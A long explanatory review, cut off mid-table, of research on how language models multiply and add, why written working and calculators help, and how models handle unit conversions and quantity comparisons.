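Multiplication needs the stronger gates because it can be used to count. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching*, prove this with a construction that works as follows for four bits. To count the 1s in 1101, put another 1 at the end and multiply by 1111:

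11011 × 1111 = 12,233,221

The ten-thousands digit, in the middle of the answer, is 3, the number of 1s in 1101, because that column adds each of the four bits exactly once. For longer strings, the construction spaces the bits out so that carries don't change the count.

Zhang and colleagues also cite proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so this upper bound does not rule it out, but neither does it show that a transformer can multiply.

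Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that numerical precision can affect how well a language model does arithmetic. The table shows how wide the hidden states must be for n-digit numbers when the number of layers is fixed.

| Task | Fixed precision | Precision that grows with log n |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | On the order of n² is enough | A constant width is enough |
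| Adding many numbers | More than any power of the input size | A constant width is enough |
| Multiplying two numbers | More than any power of n | On the order of n² is enough |

With fixed precision, a single hidden-state entry cannot hold a total that keeps growing, so the network has to spread the total over many entries.

The theorem for multiplication shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also requires a wider network for longer numbers, so it does not guarantee that one model can multiply numbers of any length. Bai's experiment is more direct evidence about four-digit multiplication, because the same two-layer network failed with one kind of training and succeeded with another.

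Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers with 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Both added numbers of up to 32 digits with more than 94% accuracy. In multiplication, the 16-bit models did clearly worse than the 32-bit models, at three digits for models with three layers and at four digits for models with five layers. This result fits the theory only loosely, since both precisions are fixed.

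### How small open models get products wrong

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested how well five small open models answer 16,991 multiplication problems directly. The set includes all 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9 and all 810 products of a one-digit and a two-digit number. The table lists the other problems and Gemma-4-E2B's accuracy.

| Digits in the two numbers | Problems | Gemma-4-E2B |
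|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 8,100 (all pairs) | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 3,000 | 18% |
| 2 and 4 | 1,000 | 11.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Gemma did much better at multiplying a two-digit number by a four-digit number (2 × 4) than at multiplying two three-digit numbers (3 × 3), although the answers have five or six digits in both cases. A 3 × 3 problem has nine partial products instead of eight, and three of them fall in the middle column, while no column of a 2 × 4 problem has more than two.

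Over the whole set, Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right, Qwen3.5-2B 56.4%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 50.4%, Gemma 28.8% and Llama-3.2-3B 25.0%. More than half the problems have no number longer than two digits, which raises these averages because the models do badly on longer numbers. Qwen3.5-2B scored 66.6% on problems with numbers of one or two digits but only 26.5% on multiplying two three-digit numbers.

The model's wrong answers could look plausible because they were usually close, with an average error of 1.1% of the correct product. For 47 × 36 = 1692, that would be an error of about 19, roughly the same as changing the tens digit by 2.

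Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the digit was off by an even amount. Random errors would do this about 44% of the time. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most errors were off by one, as a wrong carry would produce.

Bolton and colleagues compared the models' multiplication errors with an account of addition errors, in which mistakes cluster where a column is close to producing a different carry. For two-digit multiplication, this account fitted the errors worse than a flat line did. They suggest that multiplication's larger carries and many partial products blur the pattern. Carries still mattered, since the models were generally more accurate on problems without any.

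Not all small models show the even-or-odd pattern. It was weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama and Gemma. Gemma and Qwen both split numbers into single digits, so tokenization alone cannot explain the difference between them.

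## What written working and calculators change

Small language models get most products of three-digit numbers wrong when they answer directly, but they can multiply longer numbers if they write out the working. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply both ways. It struggled with two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones when it gave only the answer, but it was nearly perfect when it first wrote out the method taught in school.

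### Why written steps help

Written working turns one long calculation into several short ones, since each token adds a forward pass and each intermediate result stays in the text.

If this explanation is right, the numbers in the working should matter more than the words, and changing a number should change the answer. Zhu and colleagues tested both predictions. Training the model on working that contained only numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy. They then replaced single numbers partway through a calculation. In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model continued from the false value and got 59,471 instead of 59,451.

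The model did not always use what it had written. In one problem it had to multiply 7967 by 1, and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still copied 7967 as the partial product. Such shortcuts, usually when multiplying by 0 or 1, were the most common reason that a change did not affect the answer.

The steps also have to be small enough. Zhu and colleagues tested this on another task, finding the best path through a grid of numbers, by merging neighbouring intermediate results so that each step required up to three times as much computation. The model still got results of one or two digits right, but almost none of the longer ones.

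In theory, written working greatly extends what a transformer can compute. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite proofs that it takes transformers from problems in the class TC⁰ to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Multiplication is already in TC⁰, but they note that transformers seem to need working for it in practice.

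One reason may be that written working makes a method easier to learn. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 1101, the running answers are 1, 0, 0, 1, and each step needs only the previous answer and one new bit. Kim and Suzuki studied a version in which only some of the bits count, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). They proved that training on final answers alone takes many updates, while a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if training supplies the correct intermediate results. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a similar advantage when every bit counts. These results agree with Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment, in which the same small network succeeded only when its training included the steps.

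Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many steps the leading models of 2025 could do in one answer. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words whose numbers it had to look up and add. They then found the longest list on which the model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) managed no more than six words. With it, DeepSeek R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

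### How small errors add up

More steps also give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself. Then

probability of getting t steps right = p^t

number of steps at which this falls to s = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to about 693. Sinha and colleagues use this relationship to argue that small improvements on short tasks can greatly extend the length of tasks a model can finish.

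However, their measurements show that the error rate is not constant. In a version of the task with one word per turn and no working, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first total right, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more of these totals were wrong, the more often the model got its next update wrong, even when they scored the update separately from the total it started from. Larger models had the same weakness. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, perhaps because their training rewarded correct results, or because the software removes their old working from the conversation.

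How long a model stays accurate also depends on what each step involves. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a written counter correct at lengths where the running sum failed, since the counter only goes up by 1 at each step. It contrasts this with a study of 196 dependent tool calls, where the model did not write down which round it was on and lost track.

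Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate per token fits the accuracy of reasoning models poorly, and derived a different accuracy curve. They treat the real model as an ideal transformer with small errors in its attention. Each step of a sum needs only two digits and a carry, but the real model also gives some weight to irrelevant digits. This shifts its final hidden state slightly from the ideal one, and it writes a wrong digit if the shift exceeds a threshold, τ.

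The accuracy on a whole answer then depends on the largest such error. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this error can point in q directions, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, and that its size in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean 0. They set the standard deviation to σc, where c is the length of the task, because the same flaw in attention recurs with every similar digit. The accuracy is the probability that the error stays below the threshold:

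accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ²

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. Only r, the noise level, and q have to come from the data. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table below uses this version with r = 0.004, close to the values that fit DeepSeek R1's additions (r = 0.0039 and q = 2.3). The last column assumes a constant error rate per digit, chosen to give the same accuracy at 20 digits.

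| Digits in each number | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% |
| 10 | 92% | 68% |
| 20 | 46% | 46% |
| 40 | 14% | 22% |

On this account, a model is almost perfect up to a certain length and then gets worse quickly. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the early plateau to the model writing digits down. Noise too small to change a digit disappears when the model writes that digit, so the next step starts from a clean value.

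They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using three models that reasoned before answering. At c = 1/√r, the formula gives an accuracy of 58 to 73% for the values of q they found, so this length is a convenient way to compare the fits:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two c-digit numbers | 16 digits | 16 digits | Formula fails |
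| The same, with a prescribed digit-by-digit method | 24 digits | 32 digits | 21 digits |
| Multiplying 7869 by a c-digit number | 7 digits | 8 digits | 11 digits |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model was switching between methods, because the formula fit the results once they told the model which method to use.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. A version in which the error grows with √c fitted about as well, and Raju and Netrapalli chose c because it makes q easier to interpret. They also tried to reduce the noise by having Flash label each digit with its place, so that 7869 became 9 + 6x + 8x² + 7x³. This raised the length in the last row from 7 digits to 16, which is longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro managed with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also had Flash total each column separately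 instead of adding several long partial products, which could explain some of the gain.

### Frontier models with and without reasoning

Kreitner and colleagues measured how much reasoning helps eight frontier models from 2025, using 500 problems for each of their nine tasks. Besides the three comparison tasks, there were six calculation tasks: addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and roots, means, and standard deviations. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from 10^−14 to 10^15. The prompt forbade tools and visible steps, so models with reasoning switched off usually answered in fewer than 25 tokens.

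For the six calculation tasks, Kreitner and colleagues used a score that gives partial credit, log-sMAPE. It starts from the relative error between the model's answer and the true value:

relative error = |answer − true value| / (|answer| + |true value|)

score = −log₁₀(relative error) / 15, up to a maximum of 1

A tiny constant in the full formula avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score is roughly the share of 15 significant digits that the model gets right before its first mistake. If the true value is 1,692 and the model answers 1,690, the relative error is 0.00059 and the score is 22%. An exact answer scores 100%. Because the formula always divides by 15, a near miss on a short number still gets a low score.

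The table gives this score, followed by the percentage of exactly right answers, for some of the models.

| Model and reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Standard deviation | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 94 / 77 | 31 / 14 | 30 / 7 | 17 / 4 | 21 |
| GPT-5, maximal | 100 / 98 | 100 / 98 | 97 / 91 | 74 / 34 | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 100 / 82 | 43 / 21 | 51 / 22 | 13 / 4 | 101 |
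| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 97 / 91 | 64 / 42 | 75 / 48 | 30 / 9 | 11,901 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, none | 94 / 75 | 39 / 20 | 41 / 16 | 16 / 3 | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, maximal | 97 / 92 | 85 / 64 | 84 / 54 | 41 / 11 | 6,921 |
| GPT OSS 120B, maximal | 98 / 89 | 96 / 87 | 80 / 45 | 47 / 13 | 1,820 |

The near-perfect comparison scores hardly depended on reasoning, apart from some lower scores on intervals. With little or no reasoning, the models got only 50 to 82% of the sums exactly right, although the partial-credit score makes addition look nearly solved. Exact match is the more relevant measure for an invoice or a bank balance.

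Reasoning made the largest difference in multiplication and division. Without it, no model got more than 23% of the products exactly right, while GPT-5 at its maximal reasoning setting got 98%. Standard deviations, which combine several operations, stayed difficult even with reasoning.

Kreitner and colleagues report that reasoning models use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. This range holds for multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations in every reasoning model except GPT OSS 120B, which averaged at most about 3,100 tokens on any task. GPT OSS 120B got 87% of the multiplication problems right with 1,820 tokens each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 28% right with 13,698. Long calculations evidently need some working, but many of these models wrote far more than the arithmetic required.

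### Very long sums and products

Newer models do much better. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten of them, and a system also called Sketchpad, on 220 problems, 20 at each length. The sums had numbers of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 digits, and the products had numbers of 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 or 20 digits. Every model could use up to 32,768 tokens, including its reasoning, except in a run of the smallest model without reasoning. The frontier models ran at a high reasoning setting. Each model tried each problem once, and running out of tokens counted as an error.

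The prompt asked for the exact integer and did not mention tools. Mohsenvand does not state a rule against them, but describes no calculator or code interpreter in the models' set-up. The errors on long sums also suggest that the models worked without one, since one line of code would have given the right answer.

| System | Sums, 10–100 digits (60) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | Products, 2–10 digits (80) | Products, 15 digits (20) | Products, 20 digits (20) | All (220) |
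|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 7 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 79 | 9 | 5 | 156 |
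| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 80 | 16 | 2 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 16 | 3 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 69 | 6 | 7 | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The three frontier models got every product right and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Multiplication is much harder than addition when models answer directly, but the number of steps matters more when they write out their working. A product of two 20-digit numbers has 400 partial products, while a sum of two 1,000-digit numbers has 1,000 columns, and the model has to copy all the digits without skipping or repeating any.

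Gemini 4 Argon got 9 of the 20 longest sums right, but in 8 of its 11 failures it ran out of tokens rather than adding wrongly. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had tokens left, and the seven wrong answers they gave between them looked like correct ones, although they differed from the true sums in 1 to 637 digits. Written working can also make a weak model worse. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 problems without reasoning and only 3 with it, because it ran out of tokens on all the others.

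Sketchpad combines a further-trained version of the same Qwen3.5-0.8B with a program that manages a sheet of digits. In long multiplication, for example, the program shows the model three cells at a time, such as two digits and a carry. In one forward pass, the model gives the digit to write, the new carry and the next operation. The program writes the result and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 different views can occur, and Mohsenvand checked that the model handles every one correctly. A computer-checked proof shows that its calculations are therefore exact at any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. No finite test can give the same guarantee for ordinary written working, in which each step can also depend on all the earlier text.

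### What a calculator fixes and what it leaves

A model learns the format for calling a calculator in training or from the prompt, and the surrounding software pauses the model while the request runs. A request can be a simple expression such as `12 * 38` or a program that processes a whole table or applies a medical formula.

Mohsenvand trained a version of the Sketchpad model to use the sheet in this way during a conversation, and measured the calculation and the request separately. The sheet made no errors on 200 problems with divisions, square roots, greatest common divisors and signed sums. Most of the remaining errors were in the model's requests. The table compares the original model, which saw four examples of how to write a request, with the trained version.

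| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the sheet when the problem needs it | 80.9% | 98.9% |
| Requests the right calculation for a word problem | 78.9% | 92.8% |
| Requests the right calculation for an equation | 58.3% | 96.7% |
| Requests the right calculation for an expression within a sentence | 66.7% | 98.3% |

So after training, about 7% of the word problems still led to the wrong calculation. The share was much higher on GSM8K, whose word problems often need several steps. The trained model used the sheet on 619 of 1,069 new problems and got 327 of them right. The other 292 answers were wrong even though the software carried out every request exactly. The original model, without the sheet, solved 368 of the same 619 problems, so the training harmed the model's reasoning more than exact arithmetic helped. A frontier model would set up far more of these problems correctly,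 but a calculator would not fix the ones it set up wrongly.

Mohsenvand also proves that an answer combining several calculations can be wrong only if an operation does not do what the problem requires, an operation receives the wrong input, or the model combines the results wrongly. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these three failures. A reliable calculator removes only execution errors, so it cannot prevent a mistake such as adding kilograms to grams.

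### Adequate solution or costly substitute

Kreitner and colleagues call tools and long reasoning "merely crutches". They argue that tools can introduce delays and errors, and that long reasoning uses tokens, which limits how many calculations fit into one task. They also argue that a model that offloads its calculations cannot work with intermediate values inside a forward pass. They propose encoding each number as a single token so that the model can calculate in one pass.

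Raju and Netrapalli are less worried about long arithmetic in practice, because models can easily write code for it. They also think writing out digits helps by removing small errors that might otherwise build up in the hidden states. Sinha and colleagues take a middle position. They welcome the much longer tasks that reasoning makes possible and see tools as one way to make execution reliable. But they point out that many steps are too vague to program, and that calling the right tools in the right order is itself a long task.

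The objection about token use is strongest for written working. At the rates Kreitner and colleagues measured, 200 multiplications would take about 364,000 tokens with GPT OSS 120B and 2.7 million with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The objection is much weaker for code, because one short program can do all 200. Kreitner and colleagues also say that tools weaken a model's representations of numbers, but they did not compare models trained with and without tools, so this remains a hypothesis.

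Code is the better choice for producing exact results in bulk, wherever the software allows it. A model's ability to calculate directly matters more for the many small judgements where it is unlikely to stop and call a tool, such as noticing that a total in a report is ten times too large. Kreitner and colleagues accept that the approaches can work together, since direct calculation uses few tokens and leaves more for deciding what to calculate.

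## Units and equivalent ways of writing a quantity

A model that uses a calculator must still handle the units itself. To add the weights of a 2.4 kg parcel and an 850 g parcel, it must recognise each unit, check that the quantities have the same dimension (here, weight), recall how many grams make a kilogram, convert in the right direction and give the total in the unit the question asks for. The table shows the answer a model would give in kilograms if it got only one step wrong.

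| Step | Correct | Example of a failure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the unit | 850 is in grams | Reads 850 as kilograms | 852.4 kg |
| Check the dimension | Adds two weights | Adds 2.4 kg to a price of 38 euros | 40.4 kg |
| Recall the factor | 1 kg = 1,000 g | 1 kg = 100 g | 10.9 kg |
| Convert in the right direction | 850 ÷ 1,000 | 850 × 1,000 | 850,002.4 kg |
| Report in the unit asked for | 3,250 g = 3.25 kg | Writes the total in grams but labels it kg | 3,250 kg |

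The size of an error can help to identify which step went wrong. If a model gives the weight of an 850 g parcel as 850 kg, it is off by a factor of 1,000 and probably did not convert the number. If it answers 850,000 kg, it is off by a factor of a million and probably multiplied by 1,000 instead of dividing.

Some conversion factors are harder to recall than others. Exchange rates change over time, and converting laboratory results may require a different factor for each substance.

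Unit errors make up a small share of language models' mistakes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets by their first major error. Unit conversion accounted for 1.82% of these errors and computation for 8.45%. But many of the datasets test skills such as coding or calling software tools, where units seldom come up, so these figures do not show how often models fail when a question requires a conversion.

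### Early tests

Several studies from 2021 to 2024 treated units as a separate problem. One of them, *Masked Measurement Prediction* (2021), split each measurement into a dimension, a unit and a value, and tested how well models could predict all three from the surrounding text.

Park, Ryu and Choi (2022), in *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?*, point out that "40g of Aspirin is lethal" and "40mg of Aspirin is lethal" differ only in the unit, but only the sentence with grams is true. They tested BERT and three related models by having them fill in a missing word. One task was to decide whether two measurements, such as 3.5 g and 3500 mg, were the same or different. The models scored between 49% and 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical articles, scored highest.

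Park and colleagues also tried removing the need for conversion by using a simple rule to rewrite every measurement in a unit without a prefix before the model read it, so that 2.5 mg became 0.0025 g. This raised BioBERT's accuracy at comparing two measurements from 90.1% to 94.7%. But its accuracy at judging whether a medical measurement was normal fell from 87.0% to 77.6%, and the other three models also got worse at this. They conclude that models learn normal ranges in a particular unit, such as mg/dL for glucose. Converting everything to a common unit can therefore make this knowledge harder to use. Adding information about each digit's place worked better for the same-or-different task, raising BioBERT's accuracy from 73.0% to 90.1%.

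*NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven chat models on conversions between 18 common units. The easiest problems asked for one conversion, such as 856 grams into milligrams. The hardest combined several quantities, such as 4 days 387 hours plus 81 days, which makes 101 days 3 hours. In English, ChatGPT got 48.0% right when it received only the question and 77.3% when the prompt also told it to think step by step.

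Given four solved examples with working, ChatGPT reached 79.7% accuracy. When Xu and colleagues added the necessary conversion factors to those prompts, its accuracy fell to 76.0%, and the other six models also did worse in English. The researchers conclude that models struggle to memorise conversion factors, but this result suggests that, for common units, applying the factors caused more errors than recalling them.

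Thinking step by step did not help with every kind of rewriting. In the same study, ChatGPT turned English number words into digits with 100% accuracy when given only the question, but with 68% accuracy when it had to think step by step.

### Comparing two quantities

Deciding whether 110 cm is more than 1.2 m requires a conversion but very little arithmetic. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied how models make this kind of comparison. They measured how close two quantities are with the quantity margin:

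quantity margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units in a base unit such as the metre, and the logarithms have base 10. If the margin is positive, the first quantity is larger, and if it is negative, the second is. For 110 cm and 1.2 m:

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

So 1.2 m is larger, but only just.

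Sasaki and colleagues tested five base models, which have had no training to follow instructions: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. They also tested the instruction-trained versions of the two smaller Qwen3 models. All seven had to answer directly by writing the larger quantity. The units came from five sets:

| Setting | Units |
|---|---|
| Metric length | mm, cm, m, km |
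| Imperial length | inch, foot, yard, mile |
| Metric mass | mg, g, kg, tonne |
| Mixed length | All eight length units above |
| Mixed mass | g, kg, ounce, pound |

Accuracy fell in every model and setting as the margin approached zero. The next table gives the figures from one check, with the margins converted into ratios.

| Larger quantity divided by smaller | Accuracy when the first is larger | Accuracy when the second is larger |
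|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 87% | 88% |
| Below 1.6 | 75% | 79% |

Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system. Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 mostly into groups of three, but both showed the same fall in accuracy, so the tokenizer is unlikely to be the main cause.

The fall does not reveal how the models compare quantities. A model that converted both quantities to metres with a small error would also do worst on close pairs, as models do when they compare numbers in different notations. But the same pattern would appear if the model never converted anything and weighed up two separate cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, these cues conflict:

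number difference = log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 1.96, which favours 110 cm

unit difference = log 0.01 − log 1 = −2, which favours 1.2 m

The exact differences add up to the margin, so a model that combined them precisely would always be right. A model that combined them only roughly would do well when they agree or when one is much larger, and badly when they nearly cancel.

### Evidence for separate cues

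To distinguish these explanations, Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogate models, which are simple formulas that predict the language model's preference between the two quantities. Preference is the average log-probability per token of the first quantity as an answer minus that of the second. Each surrogate used different information about the question. The table shows how much of the variance in preference each one explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close pairs" have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger quantity is less than 1.6 times the smaller.

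| Information in the surrogate | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact number difference and exact unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| True quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

Across all pairs, the true margin predicts the model's preference fairly well, because most pairs are far apart and the model usually gets those right. On close pairs, the margin predicts almost nothing, but the direction of the two cues still explains 76% of the variance. Even the exact sizes of the two differences add little there, so the model's preference seems to depend on rough cues. Other models and unit settings gave broadly similar results.

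A straight-line formula could miss a sharp switch in preference at zero if the margin hardly varies among close pairs. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with S-shaped functions, which can represent such a switch, and the margin still explained little on close pairs. Some of the 0.763 score may come from pairs with the same unit, where the larger number is the right answer. The score measures the model's preferences, not how often it is right.

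The researchers then tested whether the cues affect the answer. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the hidden state carry a chosen variable. They replaced the model's values along those directions with values from other questions and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, they could take the number difference from a question about 500 cm and 5 cm (+2) and the unit difference from a question about 3 mm and 7 m (−3). These add up to −1, so the model should now choose the second quantity in the question it is answering.

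In Qwen3-4B-Base, the replacements worked best at the last token of the second quantity's unit, the first position where the model has processed both quantities in full. When every explanation was tested on the same question pairs, replacing the number and unit differences gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time, averaged over three layers. Replacing the two quantities on a common scale did so 80.8% of the time, and replacing all four components separately did so 77.7% of the time. Chance was 50%, and replacements along random directions scored close to that.

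This suggests that the model uses separate cues rather than converting to a common unit, which resembles the bag of heuristics that other researchers found for arithmetic. But 80.8% is far above chance, so the model seems to represent the converted quantities too, at least roughly. Sasaki and colleagues accept that rough cues and exact calculation may coexist. Their tests rank the explanations they tried but do not identify the model's procedure.

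The findings also apply only to direct answers from models with at most 32 billion parameters. In sample outputs, a Qwen3 model that reasons before answering often converted the units explicitly. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose 46.431 mm. For an easy pair, it also wrote that one length was "way larger", so written working may not entirely replace rough judgements.

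### Rewriting the same problem

A model that understands a quantity should give the same answer however a problem expresses it. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this with 3,600 short word problems about lengths, volumes and speeds. Each problem had an original wording and at least one exact rewrite:

- a decimal as a fraction (0.5 as 1/2)
- a whole number in scientific notation (8230 as 8.23 × 10^3)
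- a decimal as a percentage (0.25 as 25%)
- digits as a word (12 as twelve)
- a quantity in a smaller unit (2 m as 200 cm)

There were 1,000 rewrites of each kind, which made 8,600 prompts in all. When a rewrite changed the unit, the answer still had to be in the original unit. All five systems were compressed open models, and two were the same Qwen model at 4-bit and 8-bit compression. All had reasoning switched off except GPT-OSS-20B, which ran at its low reasoning setting.

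The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts a problem only if the model got every version of it right.

| System | Original | Fraction | Scientific notation | Percentage | Word | Smaller unit | Every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 91.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 97.7 | 100 | 99.7 | 94.2 |
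| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 100 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 87.4 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 84.8 |

The columns cover different problems, so a low score does not always mean that the rewrite caused the errors. For example, Mistral got 91.4% of the percentage versions right and 91.6% of the same problems in their original wording. Fractions lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points in every system except GPT-OSS.

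Mistral had the largest drop, from 98.0% of problems correct in their original wording to 69.9% after the units were changed. Of its 301 errors, 265 differed from the right answer by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly calculated 3630 centimetres but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

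That is a failure at the last step, reporting the answer in the requested unit. Atta-Duncan thinks the other power-of-ten errors are consistent with the same mistake, though the answers alone cannot confirm it. None of these errors exceeded a factor of 1,000, which supports this reading because a total left in centimetres is 100 times too large, while one converted in the wrong direction would be 10,000 times too large.

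Mistral seems to have general knowledge of units, since two of the four kinds of problem, repeated lengths and fractions of a container's capacity, produced 253 of the 265 errors. It still got 98% of the problems about adding two volumes right after the unit change. Its replies may also have been too short for reliable conversion. On the problems with changed units, half of its replies had no more than 11 tokens, while the Qwen systems typically wrote 170 to 200 and GPT-OSS about 50. Atta-Duncan did not test whether Mistral would make fewer mistakes if it wrote more.

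### Correct answers that the scoring program rejected

When Atta-Duncan first scored the answers to scientific-notation problems, most of those marked wrong had the right value. The prompt called for a number and a unit without specifying which formats were acceptable, and the scoring program could read 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10^4. The program marked only 0.5% of Mistral's answers to these problems correct, and between 1.7% and 34.7% of the other systems', so scientific notation appeared to be by far the biggest difficulty.

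Atta-Duncan then applied a fixed set of corrections that removed bold type, ignored capitalization in the answer label and converted scientific notation into the format the program could read. These corrections recovered between 638 and 991 correct answers per system out of 1,000 and produced the scores in the table above. Many of the remaining failures were due to token limits rather than wrong answers. The 8-bit Qwen model reached its limit of 1,024 tokens on 110 of the 1,000 problems and got 99.6% of the others right.

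The same program could read "3630 meters" because the answer had the expected form. It marked the answer wrong only because it could compare it with the correct value. In ordinary use no correct value is available, so a check on the format alone would reject some correct answers and let this error through.

To look for errors, Atta-Duncan posed each of 120 problems in three equivalent forms and took the majority answer. Across all systems and settings, the three answers were not all the same in 122 of 1,200 cases. Whenever at least two matched, the shared answer was right, so nearly all of these disagreements were false alarms. The models rarely made mistakes on this set, so the result might differ on harder problems.

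### Unfamiliar units and currencies

These tests mostly use common units. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) instead asked seven open models for facts in a wide range of units. The questions covered GDP per person in 112 currencies, food prices by weight and distances between cities, in units including the Korean geun and the Thai wa. When the prompt did not specify a unit, the models usually chose the one most common for that kind of fact, such as US dollars for GDP.

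Each score is 100 minus the average percentage error, with errors capped at 100%. The three largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, averaged 74.7 for GDP in dollars. The table shows how much the scores changed when the prompt asked for a unit other than the usual one.

| Usual unit | Large models, direct answer | Large models, written working | Small models, direct answer | Small models, written working |
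|---|---|---|---|---|
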